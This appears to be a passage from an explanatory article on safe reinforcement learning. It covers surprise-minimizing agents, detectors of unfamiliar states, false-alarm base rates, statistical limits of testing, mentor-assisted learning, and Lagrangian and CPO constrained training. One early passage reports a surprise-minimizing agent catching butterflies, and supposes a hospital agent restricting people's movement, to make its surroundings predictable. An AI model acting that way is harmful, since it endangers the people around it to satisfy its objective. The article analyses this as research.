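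The reward is Shannon surprise with the sign reversed, so it is higher for familiar states. The policy also receives the distribution's parameters, so it can learn both to seek familiar states now and to make future states more familiar.

The agent learned to play Tetris almost perfectly, matching an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. In the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid that began each episode sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge, while agents rewarded for seeking novelty jumped off.

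In all these environments, disruptions occur without the agent causing them and make the world less predictable. Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games, which lack this property. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) tested a surprise-minimizing agent in a static maze built to show this failure, and the agent stood still. This is the "dark room problem", in which such an agent has no reason to leave a place where nothing changes. The opposite failure is the "noisy-TV problem", in which a novelty-seeking agent gets stuck watching random noise.

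A hospital cart trained to minimize surprise could stay in a cupboard and make no deliveries. It would not necessarily avoid the stairs either, because a fall produces only a few very surprising readings, and a broken cart at the bottom may then produce the same reading for the rest of the episode. Berseth and colleagues showed that their agent will accept high surprise early on in exchange for low surprise later. In their experiment it did so to reach a safe room, but the reward does not distinguish a safe room from the foot of the stairs. They acknowledge that adding or removing a type of observation can strongly change the agent's behaviour, so much depends on what the sensors measure.

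Minimizing surprise can also put others at risk. In a second environment built by Hugessen and colleagues, butterflies fly at random, and the surprise-minimizing agent learned to catch them because this made the scene less varied. In a hospital corridor, where most of the variety comes from people, such an agent might learn to restrict their movement.

Avoiding surprise therefore keeps an agent safe only where harm is unpredictable and safe states are predictable. In those conditions, it can be a useful addition to a task reward. Berseth and colleagues found that it considerably reduced falls while a simulated humanoid learned to walk.

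### Detecting unfamiliar states

An agent can use surprise without having to avoid it. A detector can calculate a score at every step and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. In *Image-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsically Motivated Stimuli*, Valencia, Williams and colleagues (2024) distinguish novelty, which comes from comparing an observation with memory, from surprise, which comes from comparing it with a prediction. Three common detectors each use novelty, surprise or neither.

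**Distance from the training data** measures novelty. The simplest version stores the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the training states and scores a new state x as

$$z=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations in quantities that normally vary little. This detects a speed the cart has never reached, but not a wet floor on which its speed and position still look normal.

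**Prediction error** measures surprise as the gap between the next state a network predicts, given the current state and action, and the state that actually follows. PEDM, a widely used version, trains several networks that each predict several possible next states, and uses the smallest gap as the score. This avoids an alarm when the real outcome matches one of the predictions. On a wet floor, the score rises as soon as the cart brakes and doesn't slow down as predicted.

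**Ensemble disagreement** measures how much the predictions of several such networks differ. Each network trains on a different random sample of the data, so their predictions tend to be similar where data was plentiful and to differ where it was scarce. The score can be computed before the agent acts, when an alarm is most valuable, because it doesn't require the actual outcome. However, the networks may all make the same wrong prediction. If they were all trained on dry floors, they will all predict a normal stop on a wet one.

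*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares fifteen detectors in six simulated environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. The four simulated faults are noisy sensors, sensors that drop out, a sudden shift in the readings, and an actuator that sticks. The main metric in the table, AUROC, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen faulty step higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5.

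| Detector | AUROC | Normal steps flagged when it catches 95% of faulty steps | Average delay before an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from training data | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53 steps |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27 steps |
| Prediction error (PEDM) | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 steps |
| Their own detector (ACTI) | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11 steps |

The delays are for a different threshold, which flags about 5 percent of normal steps. ACTI compares how well one network predicts the next state with how well another reconstructs the previous one, but a version with only the forward prediction did as well or slightly better, and the paper recommends using that version. The improvement over older detectors seems to come from simpler techniques, such as averaging the score over 20 steps and comparing it with the normal score for that point in the episode.

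Other faults are much harder to detect. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew tested eight detectors against nine faults in a simulated Moon landing (*OOD-RL-Bench*, July 2026). No detector was best at everything. The best AUROC for noisy sensors was almost perfect, at 0.999. It was only 0.697 for delayed readings like those of the cart near the stairs, and 0.636 for a fault that changed the craft's motion only when the main engine fired. For a fault that altered how far the craft moved at each step, PEDM's AUROC rose with severity, from 0.61 for the mildest version tested to 0.93 for the most severe.

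A good AUROC also does not guarantee a timely alarm. PEDM had the best average AUROC in *OOD-RL-Bench*, but its alarm came an average of 272 steps after the fault, out of a possible 334. The benchmark set the alarm threshold at the highest score seen on normal data, which makes false alarms rare but leaves many real faults undetected for a long time. A lower threshold gives faster alarms, but more of them are false.

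### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a dangerous event occurs once in 10,000 steps. A detector catches 99 percent of these events and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of normal steps. In a million steps there are 100 events, and the detector catches 99. There are also 999,900 normal steps, which produce 9,999 false alarms. The probability that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{99}{99+9{,}999}\approx 0.0098$$

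or about 1 percent. At ten steps a second, the cart meets a real event about every 17 minutes and has a false alarm about every 10 seconds.

A false-alarm rate of 1 percent is not unusually high. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) accepts this rate by setting its threshold so that 99 percent of normal scores fall below it. At the 5 percent rate in the comparison of fifteen detectors, only about one alarm in 500 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, a detector would have to raise a false alarm on only about one normal step in 10,000.

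Standard test results do not show this problem, because AUROC does not depend on how common the events are, and both of the 2026 comparisons match every faulty step with one normal step. On evenly balanced data like this, the same detector from the example would be right in 99 percent of its alarms, because the events are more common.

One remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row, since a wet floor lasts longer than one step. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur by chance once in a million steps, and about 99 percent of the triple alarms would be real. But false alarms tend to come in groups. A new carpet can set off the detector at every step until the cart has crossed it. Waiting also delays detection. When Mittag and colleagues averaged ACTI's score over 20 steps for faults of medium severity, its AUROC rose from 0.929 to 0.969, but the average delay grew from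 2.2 to 6.2 steps. At 2 metres per second and ten steps a second, the cart would travel another 80 centimetres in those four extra steps.

The calculation also requires the detector's catch rate and the event's frequency, and nobody knows either for unforeseen events. Engineers can measure a 99 percent catch rate only on faults they thought of and introduced themselves. They can estimate how often the cleaners wax the floor, but not how often an event they haven't thought of will happen.

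## The argument for readiness before deployment

A deployed agent has to act when an unforeseen event happens, however rare such events are. People usually conclude that developers need to be confident an agent will behave safely in novel situations before they release it. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) starts from this requirement. The full argument has four premises and a conclusion.

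1. In use, the agent will meet events that its training did not include.
2. Some of these events can lead to a catastrophe, which is a harm that nobody can undo.
3. The agent cannot learn to avoid a catastrophe by repetition, because the first one already does the harm.
4. Testing cannot list all such events or rule them out.
5. Therefore, the ability to respond to them must be present at deployment.

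### When the first three premises hold

Whether the first premise holds depends on the task. A chess program will never face a new kind of piece, but a robot in a hospital corridor may meet situations that its training didn't cover. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns in an overview that many learned systems are deployed with some risk of failing in an unknown scenario, because they lack the guarantees of control engineering. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) argue in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that any sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet novel scenarios, even if it trained in a laboratory where every mistake was harmless.

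They use "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, from a crashed robotic vehicle or a serious medical error to a disaster for a whole society. By this definition, the second premise is true of the hospital cart but not of an agent that plays video games.

The third premise rules out ordinary trial and error. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) raises the same problem for methods that learn about danger by visiting dangerous states, since those states may damage the robot. But a fleet can learn from an accident that breaks one robot. If a hospital has 50 carts and one falls downstairs, the developers can retrain the other 49. Whether a loss is a catastrophe therefore depends on who bears it. The hospital can pay to repair a wrecked cart, but if the cart lands on a patient, retraining the others doesn't help that patient.

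### What a clean test record proves

The fourth premise has a statistical basis. Suppose a cart completes n test trips without a fall, and its true chance of falling on any one trip is p. If the trips are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean record 5 percent of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

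By the rule of three, after n trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons and credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?"

After 500 clean trips, the hospital can therefore rule out a fall rate above 0.6 percent, or one in 167. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, it needs 3,000 clean trips, which take one cart 75 days at 40 trips a day. A limit of one in a million requires 3 million clean trips, which would take one cart 205 years or a fleet of 50 about four years. If one fall occurs during the test, showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 4,740 trips instead of 3,000.

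Small tests are weak evidence that a system rarely fails. In *RL-STPA*, a simulated delivery drone flew around a tree in still air 20 times out of 20, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14 percent. At the top of its approved wind range, the drone succeeded in 19 of 20 flights, which is compatible with a failure rate of almost 22 percent.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate the safety of self-driving cars before release. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives their central figure of 275 million miles, which a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars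 driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

The result is an upper limit, not an estimate. Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. A cart with 500 clean trips may be perfectly safe, but 500 trips are too few to show it.

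More testing can shrink 3/n, but only for the conditions tested. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) assesses a car's safety software within one "operational slice", for example a city junction on a dry day, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with software version 5.2. Changing the speed range or the software version makes it a different slice. This is a problem for an agent that keeps learning, because its policy changes while engineers are still running the trials.

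Suppose the hospital completes its 3 million trips without a fall, all on unwaxed floors. After deployment, one trip in 100 crosses wax, and the cart falls on one in 50 of those trips. Wax alone causes an average of one fall every 5,000 trips, which is 200 times the rate the hospital believes it has ruled out. Another 3 million trips on unwaxed floors would not reveal the error.

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases, which no amount of testing can do. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses proof because a purely statistical guarantee would need an unrealistic amount of data. Its agents broke no safety rule in four simulated environments. However, the proof assumes a correct model of how the relevant objects move and a known limit on the error in detecting them. For example, a proof based on a model of a dry floor does not cover a waxed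 one.

### Learning without a second chance

Plaut, Zhu and Russell examine whether an agent can learn at all when one mistake may be final. In their model, the agent receives an input in each round, such as a sensor reading, and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who demonstrates the right one. The payoff μ_t is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs:

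$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

Here x_t is the input, y_t the action and T the number of rounds. The product is the probability of surviving all T rounds. Standard learning theory adds the payoffs instead, which hides the danger. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 in every round scores 999 out of 1,000 by addition, but its chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37 percent. One round with a payoff of zero lowers the sum by only one point but makes the product zero.

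The agent never observes the payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's demonstrations. Its regret is the logarithm of the mentor's survival probability minus the logarithm of its own. If the mentor would survive with probability 99 percent and the agent with probability 90 percent, the regret is 0.095. As T grows, a good algorithm should bring the regret toward zero and ask for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

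Their first theorem shows that, in general, if the share of rounds in which the agent queries its mentor shrinks to zero, the worst-case regret grows without limit. This holds even when the mentor never makes a mistake, so in the worst case an agent that stops relying on the mentor is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually.

The proof constructs a world that is hard to learn. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, with no pattern from one section to the next, so a query in one section teaches the agent nothing about the others. With a million rounds, 100,000 sections and 10,000 queries, the agent must guess in at least 90,000 sections, even if every query falls in a different one. It guesses wrong about half the time, which makes about 450,000 wrong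 choices. With the steepest risks the proof considers, each wrong choice has an average risk of only 1 in 400,000, but the agent still has about a 32 percent chance of surviving all million rounds. With 100 million rounds, about 215,000 queries and correspondingly smaller sections, the chance of survival drops to about 8 percent.

This world becomes more intricate the longer the agent has to survive in it, whereas hospital corridors presumably do not. So the theorem does not predict that real agents will fail, but it does show that no algorithm can guarantee both safety and independence without some assumption about the world.

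The second theorem states assumptions that are sufficient. One is local generalization, which means that the mentor's action for one input is almost as safe for a similar input:

$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

where π^m is the mentor's policy and L is a constant. If a doctor can safely ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, then a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location is probably harmless too. The mentor must also have at least some fixed chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round.

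Finally, the mentor's rule must be simple enough to learn. One measure of this is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which a family of rules can produce every possible combination of answers. The family "brake when the stairs are closer than some distance" has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule brakes at 4 metres but not at 2. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are random enough that no opponent can place each one exactly. If an opponent can place them exactly, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition, and the braking family's is infinite. The guarantee for that family therefore doesn't cover a thief who can choose exactly where the cart meets an obstacle.

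Under these conditions, an algorithm that asks for help with unfamiliar inputs brings both the regret and the query rate towards zero. If n is the number of dimensions of the input and the inputs stay within a fixed range, the limits shrink roughly as

$$\text{regret}\sim T^{-1/(2n+1)},\qquad \text{queries per round}\sim T^{-1/(4n+2)}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. This can be extremely slow. With two dimensions, such as speed and distance, halving the guaranteed query rate takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. With ten dimensions, it takes about 4 trillion times as many. These are upper limits and an agent might do much better, but a camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the theorem offers little practical reassurance for an agent that learns from images.

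Plaut and colleagues also leave open whether standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs measure distance in a way that satisfies local generalization. If they don't, the agent may treat a dangerous input as familiar and fail to ask for help.

A sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the positive result to MDPs in which the agent must earn reward as well as survive. It illustrates the basic difficulty with an agent choosing between two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell from experience which is which. Theorists have avoided this problem by assuming that every error is recoverable, that the agent has prior knowledge, or that it can get help. Where errors are not recoverable, the agent needs either prior knowledge or access to help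 from the first day.

The theorems support the argument for readiness, but they also change what readiness requires. The agent in these proofs starts with no experience of its surroundings. Under the stated assumptions, it only needs to be able to compare a new input with old ones and reach a competent mentor. However, its safety only approaches the mentor's. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, perhaps nobody should use an agent for it.

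### Objections and replies

A developer could reject the first premise by keeping the agent in known conditions. Where a wall or a locked gate enforces the limit, as with a robot arm in a cage, this may be all the protection people nearby need. It works less well outdoors. The drone in *RL-STPA* is approved only for light wind, but the wind can rise during a flight. In simulation, the drone's success rate at avoiding an obstacle fell to 55 percent at 9 metres per second and 40 percent at 18. A drone in a rising wind has to detect that it is leaving its approved range and land, which is itself a response to conditions its training did not cover. The restriction must also cover the right conditions, since a rule against wet floors does not keep the cart off waxed ones.

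Staged deployment means releasing a system before testing is complete and doing part of the testing in use. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) explains that this is hard to avoid because only large-scale use can settle how safe a car is, but developers want to know that before they allow it. The paper proposes combining testing with engineering rigour, feedback after release and a strong safety culture. Companies do expand in stages. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis were open to the public in ten US cities by early 2026, with more planned. Salako and Muhammad describe a formal version of staged deployment called "confidence bootstrapping", in which each period of safe operation justifies a somewhat larger next step.

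The steps are small if the clean record is the only evidence. After 3,000 clean trips, the fall rate could still be one in 1,000, and at that rate the risk of a fall reaches 1 percent after ten more trips. Larger steps need other evidence, such as a good record with similar systems. Staged deployment is also poor at finding rare events. A pilot of 10,000 trips has a 1 percent chance of including an event that happens once in a million trips. If 50 hospitals then run 50 carts each, they make 100,000 trips a day and encounter the event about every ten days. Staging limits how many people an early failure can hurt, which is a strong reason to do it. But the first cart to encounter the event still has to cope with it.

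A person standing by could respond instead of the agent, as the mentor does in the theorems. This is reasonable when there is time to ask, but the cart on the waxed floor goes over the edge 2 seconds after it starts to brake, too soon for a porter at the other end of the corridor to reach it. Using a video game where a bad jump ends in lava, Kenton and colleagues tested whether disagreement among five trained agents could warn a person of danger. The warnings were more accurate one step before the catastrophe than ten steps before it, but an agent already in mid-air can't avoid the lava. Xie and colleagues (2022) note in *When to Ask for Help* that people must also watch standard agents constantly to know when to intervene. They train agents to detect irreversible states and request help themselves. This reduces the burden on people, but it does so by giving the agent part of the ability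 that the person standing by was meant to replace.

The person may also fail to see the problem. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, note that a mentor might not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never have taken those actions. For example, a porter who has always walked slowly past the stairs may not know what speed is unsafe with a loaded cart.

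The remaining objection, that developers could train on so much variety that little remains unexpected, is partly right, because variety helps. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents trained on 10,000 simple mazes handled new ones perfectly, whereas their own standard agent still sometimes walked into lava after training on 1,000. By the rule of three, if developers draw k training corridors at random from all the corridors the cart will ever use, they will probably include any condition found in more than 3/k of those corridors. With 10,000 training corridors, they will probably miss some conditions rarer than about one in 3,300. But developers seldom have a random sample of future conditions. They usually have a simulator, which includes only the conditions that somebody programmed.

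### Preparing for what nobody foresaw

Requiring an agent to be ready for unforeseen events can seem contradictory, because nobody can prepare it for an event they haven't foreseen.

Designers can prepare one response that suits many events without foreseeing any particular one. For example, a cart can slow down, stop away from the stairs and call a porter whenever its movements no longer match its predictions, whether the cause is wax, a child pulling on it or a jammed wheel. Its designers need a signal that something is wrong and an action that is usually safe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) adds that a subsystem for bringing a car to a safe stop is relatively simple and might not need machine learning, so engineers could verify it by conventional methods. This makes the response easier to check than the driving policy it protects.

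*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) formalizes the idea for risks that an agent cannot avoid and must handle as they arise, such as slippery roads. It defines a set of alternative transition functions and requires that the agent's performance not fall significantly under any of them. The designers do not need to know which disturbance will happen, but they must choose the set, and the requirement does not cover events outside it.

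Cohen and Hutter go further, with an agent that avoids new kinds of failure even if nobody has specified them. The agent keeps many models of how the world might work, each with a probability. In each round it takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to, say, 95 percent. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across these models. If that result looks poor compared with what the mentor might achieve, the agent lets the mentor act. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably never cause an event that has not happened before. For example, if no cart has ever gone down the stairs, such an agent will very probably not send one there.

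The proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, and in general no computer could carry out the calculations. Pessimism also keeps the agent from trying harmless new things, such as a useful new route, unless the mentor tries them. Cohen and Hutter cite an earlier experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. The theorem shows that preparing for unspecified events is logically possible, but developers cannot simply install such an agent.

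No prepared response is safe in every situation. Braking is right when a child grabs the cart, but it may be useless once the cart is sliding on wax. Stopping is right in an empty corridor, but during an evacuation a cart stopped in a fire door would block people's way out.

### The conclusion that survives

The fourth premise also weakens the conclusion it is supposed to support. If testing cannot list every unexpected event, it also cannot show that an agent is ready for all of them. Anyone who insists on proof of complete readiness before deployment will never deploy anything, including systems that would save lives. The argument also doesn't account for how likely a catastrophe is. A remote chance of one may be acceptable if the agent does enough good, as it is for many medicines.

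When an agent could cause irreparable harm and nobody can confine it to tested conditions, it is still reasonable to require a way to detect unfamiliar conditions and a usually safe response to them from the first day of use. A fence, a simple braking system or a supervisor can provide part of this protection, as long as it acts before the agent reaches a state from which it cannot recover. When mistakes are minor and reversible, the agent can learn during use.

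Partial readiness is worth having however rare unforeseen events are. If a response prevents nine out of ten of the catastrophes that these events would otherwise cause, it cuts the number of catastrophes tenfold, whether there would have been one a year or one a century. However, the share it prevents may be lower for unforeseen events than the share engineers measure, as with a detector's catch rate.

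## Training an agent to keep within a limit

Responding well to unfamiliar conditions is not much use if the agent is already dangerous in familiar ones. A constrained MDP limits how much cost a policy may incur, but it doesn't provide a way to find a policy that meets the limit. Most researchers use one of two families of methods to find one. Lagrangian methods subtract a penalty proportional to cost from the agent's reward and adjust the size of the penalty during training. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) restricts each policy update so that the predicted cost stays within the limit.

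### A price that adjusts itself

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the Lagrangian idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine before training. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training program raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

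The adjustable fine is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. If J_r is a policy's expected return and J_c its expected cost, the training program tries to solve

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

It does this by alternating between two updates. The policy update makes actions more probable if they score well on A_r − λA_c. Here A_r is how much more return an action brings than the policy's average in that state, and A_c is the same comparison for cost. The program then measures the average cost J of recent episodes and updates the price:

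$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J-d)\big)$$

where η sets how fast the price changes. Suppose the limit d is 25, the measured cost J is 45, η is 0.05 and λ starts at zero. The cost is 20 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.05 × 20, to 1. An action that adds one unit of cost is now worth taking only if it also adds more than one unit of reward. If the next measured cost were 15, λ would fall by 0.5. The maximum in the formula stops λ from becoming negative, which would reward the agent for causing harm.

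The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes λ as a learned penalty weight and notes that adding it to a standard algorithm takes relatively little new code. The best-known version, PPO-Lagrangian, builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular policy-gradient algorithm that discourages large policy changes in any one update.

### Why the cost oscillates

The multiplier adds up past violations, so it keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling quickly. By the time the cost reaches the limit, the multiplier is far too high and the agent becomes overcautious. The multiplier then falls while the cost is below the limit, until it is too low.

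A simple model of the hospital cart shows the cycle. Suppose the cart's cost holds steady when λ is 1. For each point that λ is above 1, the cost falls by 10 before the next measurement, and for each point below 1, it rises by 10. The limit is still 25 and η is still 0.05.

| Update | Measured cost | λ after the update | Measured cost with a proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 1.0 | 45 |
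| 2 | 45 | 2.0 | 35 |
| 3 | 35 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 4 | 20 | 2.25 | 20 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 1.4 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 22.5 |
| 7 | 10.6 | 0 | 25 |
| 8 | 20.6 | 0 | 26.3 |
| 9 | 30.6 | 0.3 | 26.3 |
| 10 | 37.8 | 0.9 | 25.6 |

At the fourth update, the cost is within the limit, but λ is still more than twice its correct value. By the ninth, the cost is over the limit again, so the safety of the finished cart depends on when the developers happen to stop training.

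The last column shows a remedy that Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020). They recognized the usual update as what control engineers call integral control, which responds to the accumulated error. In their experiments, the cost and the multiplier rose and fell a quarter of a cycle apart, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. They added a proportional term, which responds to the size of the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to how the cost is changing. In the table, the proportional term adds 0.05 × (J − 25) to the multiplier at each update. The cost then settles near the limit and never again exceeds it by more than 1.25.

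Oscillation matters a great deal if the agent learns on real hardware, but less if it trains entirely in a simulator and the developers choose a good moment to stop. Stooke and colleagues point out that convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods rely on updating the multiplier more slowly than the policy. This implies that the agent may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

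A limit of zero causes a different problem. Costs in robot tasks are never negative, so J − d is never negative either, and the multiplier λ can never fall. If an untrained cart has a cost of 45 in each of its first 20 updates, λ rises by 2.25 each time and reaches 45. It stays at least that high even if the cart later drives perfectly and a multiplier of 3 would have been enough. Wagner and colleagues note that results therefore depend heavily on λ's starting value. A low one can permit unsafe behaviour, and a high one can make the agent too cautious for the rest of training.

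### Small steps under a limit

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) avoids a slowly changing price by solving a small constrained problem at every update. It builds on trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that keeps each new policy close to the old one, because estimates made from the old policy's experience are reliable only for similar policies. CPO looks for the change Δ in the network's weights that solves

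$$\max_{\Delta}\; g^{\top}\Delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^{\top}\Delta\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta\le\delta$$

The vectors g and b show how the return and the cost change as the weights change, and c is the current cost minus the limit. The first constraint is a linearized cost limit, which approximates the cost as a straight-line function of the weights. This is accurate only for small changes, so the second constraint keeps the change small. The matrix H measures how much a change in the weights alters the policy's action probabilities, and δ is the largest alteration allowed.

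If the cart's cost is 20 and the limit is 25, CPO picks the small step that improves the return most while raising the predicted cost by no more than 5. If the cost is 45, the step has to lower it by at least 20. If no small step can lower it by more than 8, CPO switches to recovery. It ignores the return and takes the steps that lower the cost fastest until an ordinary step can meet the limit again. After calculating any step, CPO checks it against the sampled data and shortens it if necessary.

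CPO also calculates a multiplier for the cost, but it starts from scratch at each update, so past violations do not accumulate. The paper proves a limit on how unsafe one update can make the policy:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here ε measures how much the new policy's actions change the expected cost in the state where they change it most. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and δ of 0.01, the second term is about 1,400 times ε, so the theorem allows a cost 14 above the limit even when ε is 0.01. The theorem also assumes an exact solution to the constrained problem, which the practical algorithm only approximates. To allow for these errors, the original experiments mostly used a stricter cost that included the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

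In those experiments, CPO kept the cost close to the limit, and almost exactly on it in the simplest tasks. A Lagrangian method with the same kind of small policy steps often corrected too much or too little. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower area. Under the Lagrangian method, it roughly met the limit for about 350 iterations because it had not yet learned to run. Once it learned, its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 kept a simpler robot within the limit but could greatly reduce its return.

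### Robots among hazards

The 2017 experiments covered only a few tasks, and researchers tested their methods in different environments, which made results hard to compare. OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019 as a common set of tests. It has three simulated robots. Point moves on a flat plane and can turn, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each robot has three tasks: reaching a series of goals, pressing the correct buttons, and pushing a box to a target.

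The robot has to do this among several kinds of obstacles. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot should not enter. Vases are fragile blocks, pillars are fixed barriers and "gremlins" are moving objects. By default, the cost is 1 for each time step when the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the agent cannot succeed by memorizing a route. The obstacles come at two levels of difficulty, which makes 18 constrained environments.

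*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, compares CPO with Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO in these environments. The table shows averages over all 18 environments, with three training runs in each. Values are scaled so that ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, equals 1. "Excess cost" is the amount by which the finished policy exceeded the limit, and "cost during training" covers the whole run.

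| Method | Return | Excess cost | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all the excess cost but also lost between two-thirds and three-quarters of the return. CPO kept most of the return because it mostly failed to enforce the limit. OpenAI called the Lagrangian methods "surprisingly better than CPO", reversing the 2017 finding. The new result did not come from a rival group, since all three researchers behind it worked at OpenAI and one of them, Achiam, was also first author on the CPO paper.

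The likely cause is CPO's approximations. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Safety-Gymnasium* that CPO relies on simplified formulas and on inverting very large matrices, which can occasionally produce bad policy updates. Their benchmark succeeds Safety Gym, whose connection to its physics simulator had not been updated since 2021. It keeps the three original robots and adds others, including a racing car and another four-legged robot. New tasks include moving as fast as possible under a speed limit, and some environments give the agent only camera images or involve several agents. An accompanying library, SafePO, contains 16 training algorithms, so researchers can compare a new method with existing ones without rewriting them.

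Most studies on these benchmarks set the cost limit at 25 per episode. A navigation episode normally lasts 1,000 steps, so the robot is allowed to spend 2.5 percent of its time acting unsafely. That allowance would be hard to justify for a cart that operates around patients.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared twelve methods at this limit on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs each. PPO-Lagrangian still did well, but its cost was over the limit on four tasks, usually by less than 2. CPO's cost was slightly over the limit on the Point goal task, at 26.9, and further over on the Car button task, at 33.3. Damping the oscillations does not guarantee a better final policy. On the Point goal task, the PID version of PPO-Lagrangian had a return of only 6.4, while the ordinary version had a return of 21.8 at a lower cost.

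Their own method, CSPO, keeps the multiplier but adds an immediate correction whenever the policy exceeds the limit. The effective price is

$$\lambda+\frac{\alpha\,\max(0,\,J-d)}{\lVert\nabla J\rVert^{2}}$$

where ∇J is the steepness of the cost, or how quickly it changes as the policy changes, and α sets the strength of the correction. If the cost is steep, a small correction is enough and a large one would overshoot. If the cost is nearly flat, only a large correction will bring it down. The extra term disappears as soon as the policy is within the limit.

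CSPO's average cost was below 25 on all nine tasks. On all four navigation tasks, it had the highest return of any method that stayed within the limit. On a running task with a simulated half-cheetah, several other methods had higher returns and also stayed within the limit. The results depend partly on α, which was 0.85 for running tasks and 0.3 for navigation.

### When the limit is zero

A cost of 25 is unacceptable if a single unsafe step can be catastrophic. In a study that first appeared in December 2025 and was later revised, Wagner and colleagues therefore gave every method a limit of zero. They trained each agent for 20 million steps, repeated the training five times from different random starting weights, and averaged the results from the last 50 episodes of training. The table shows the results for the harder version of the Point goal task.

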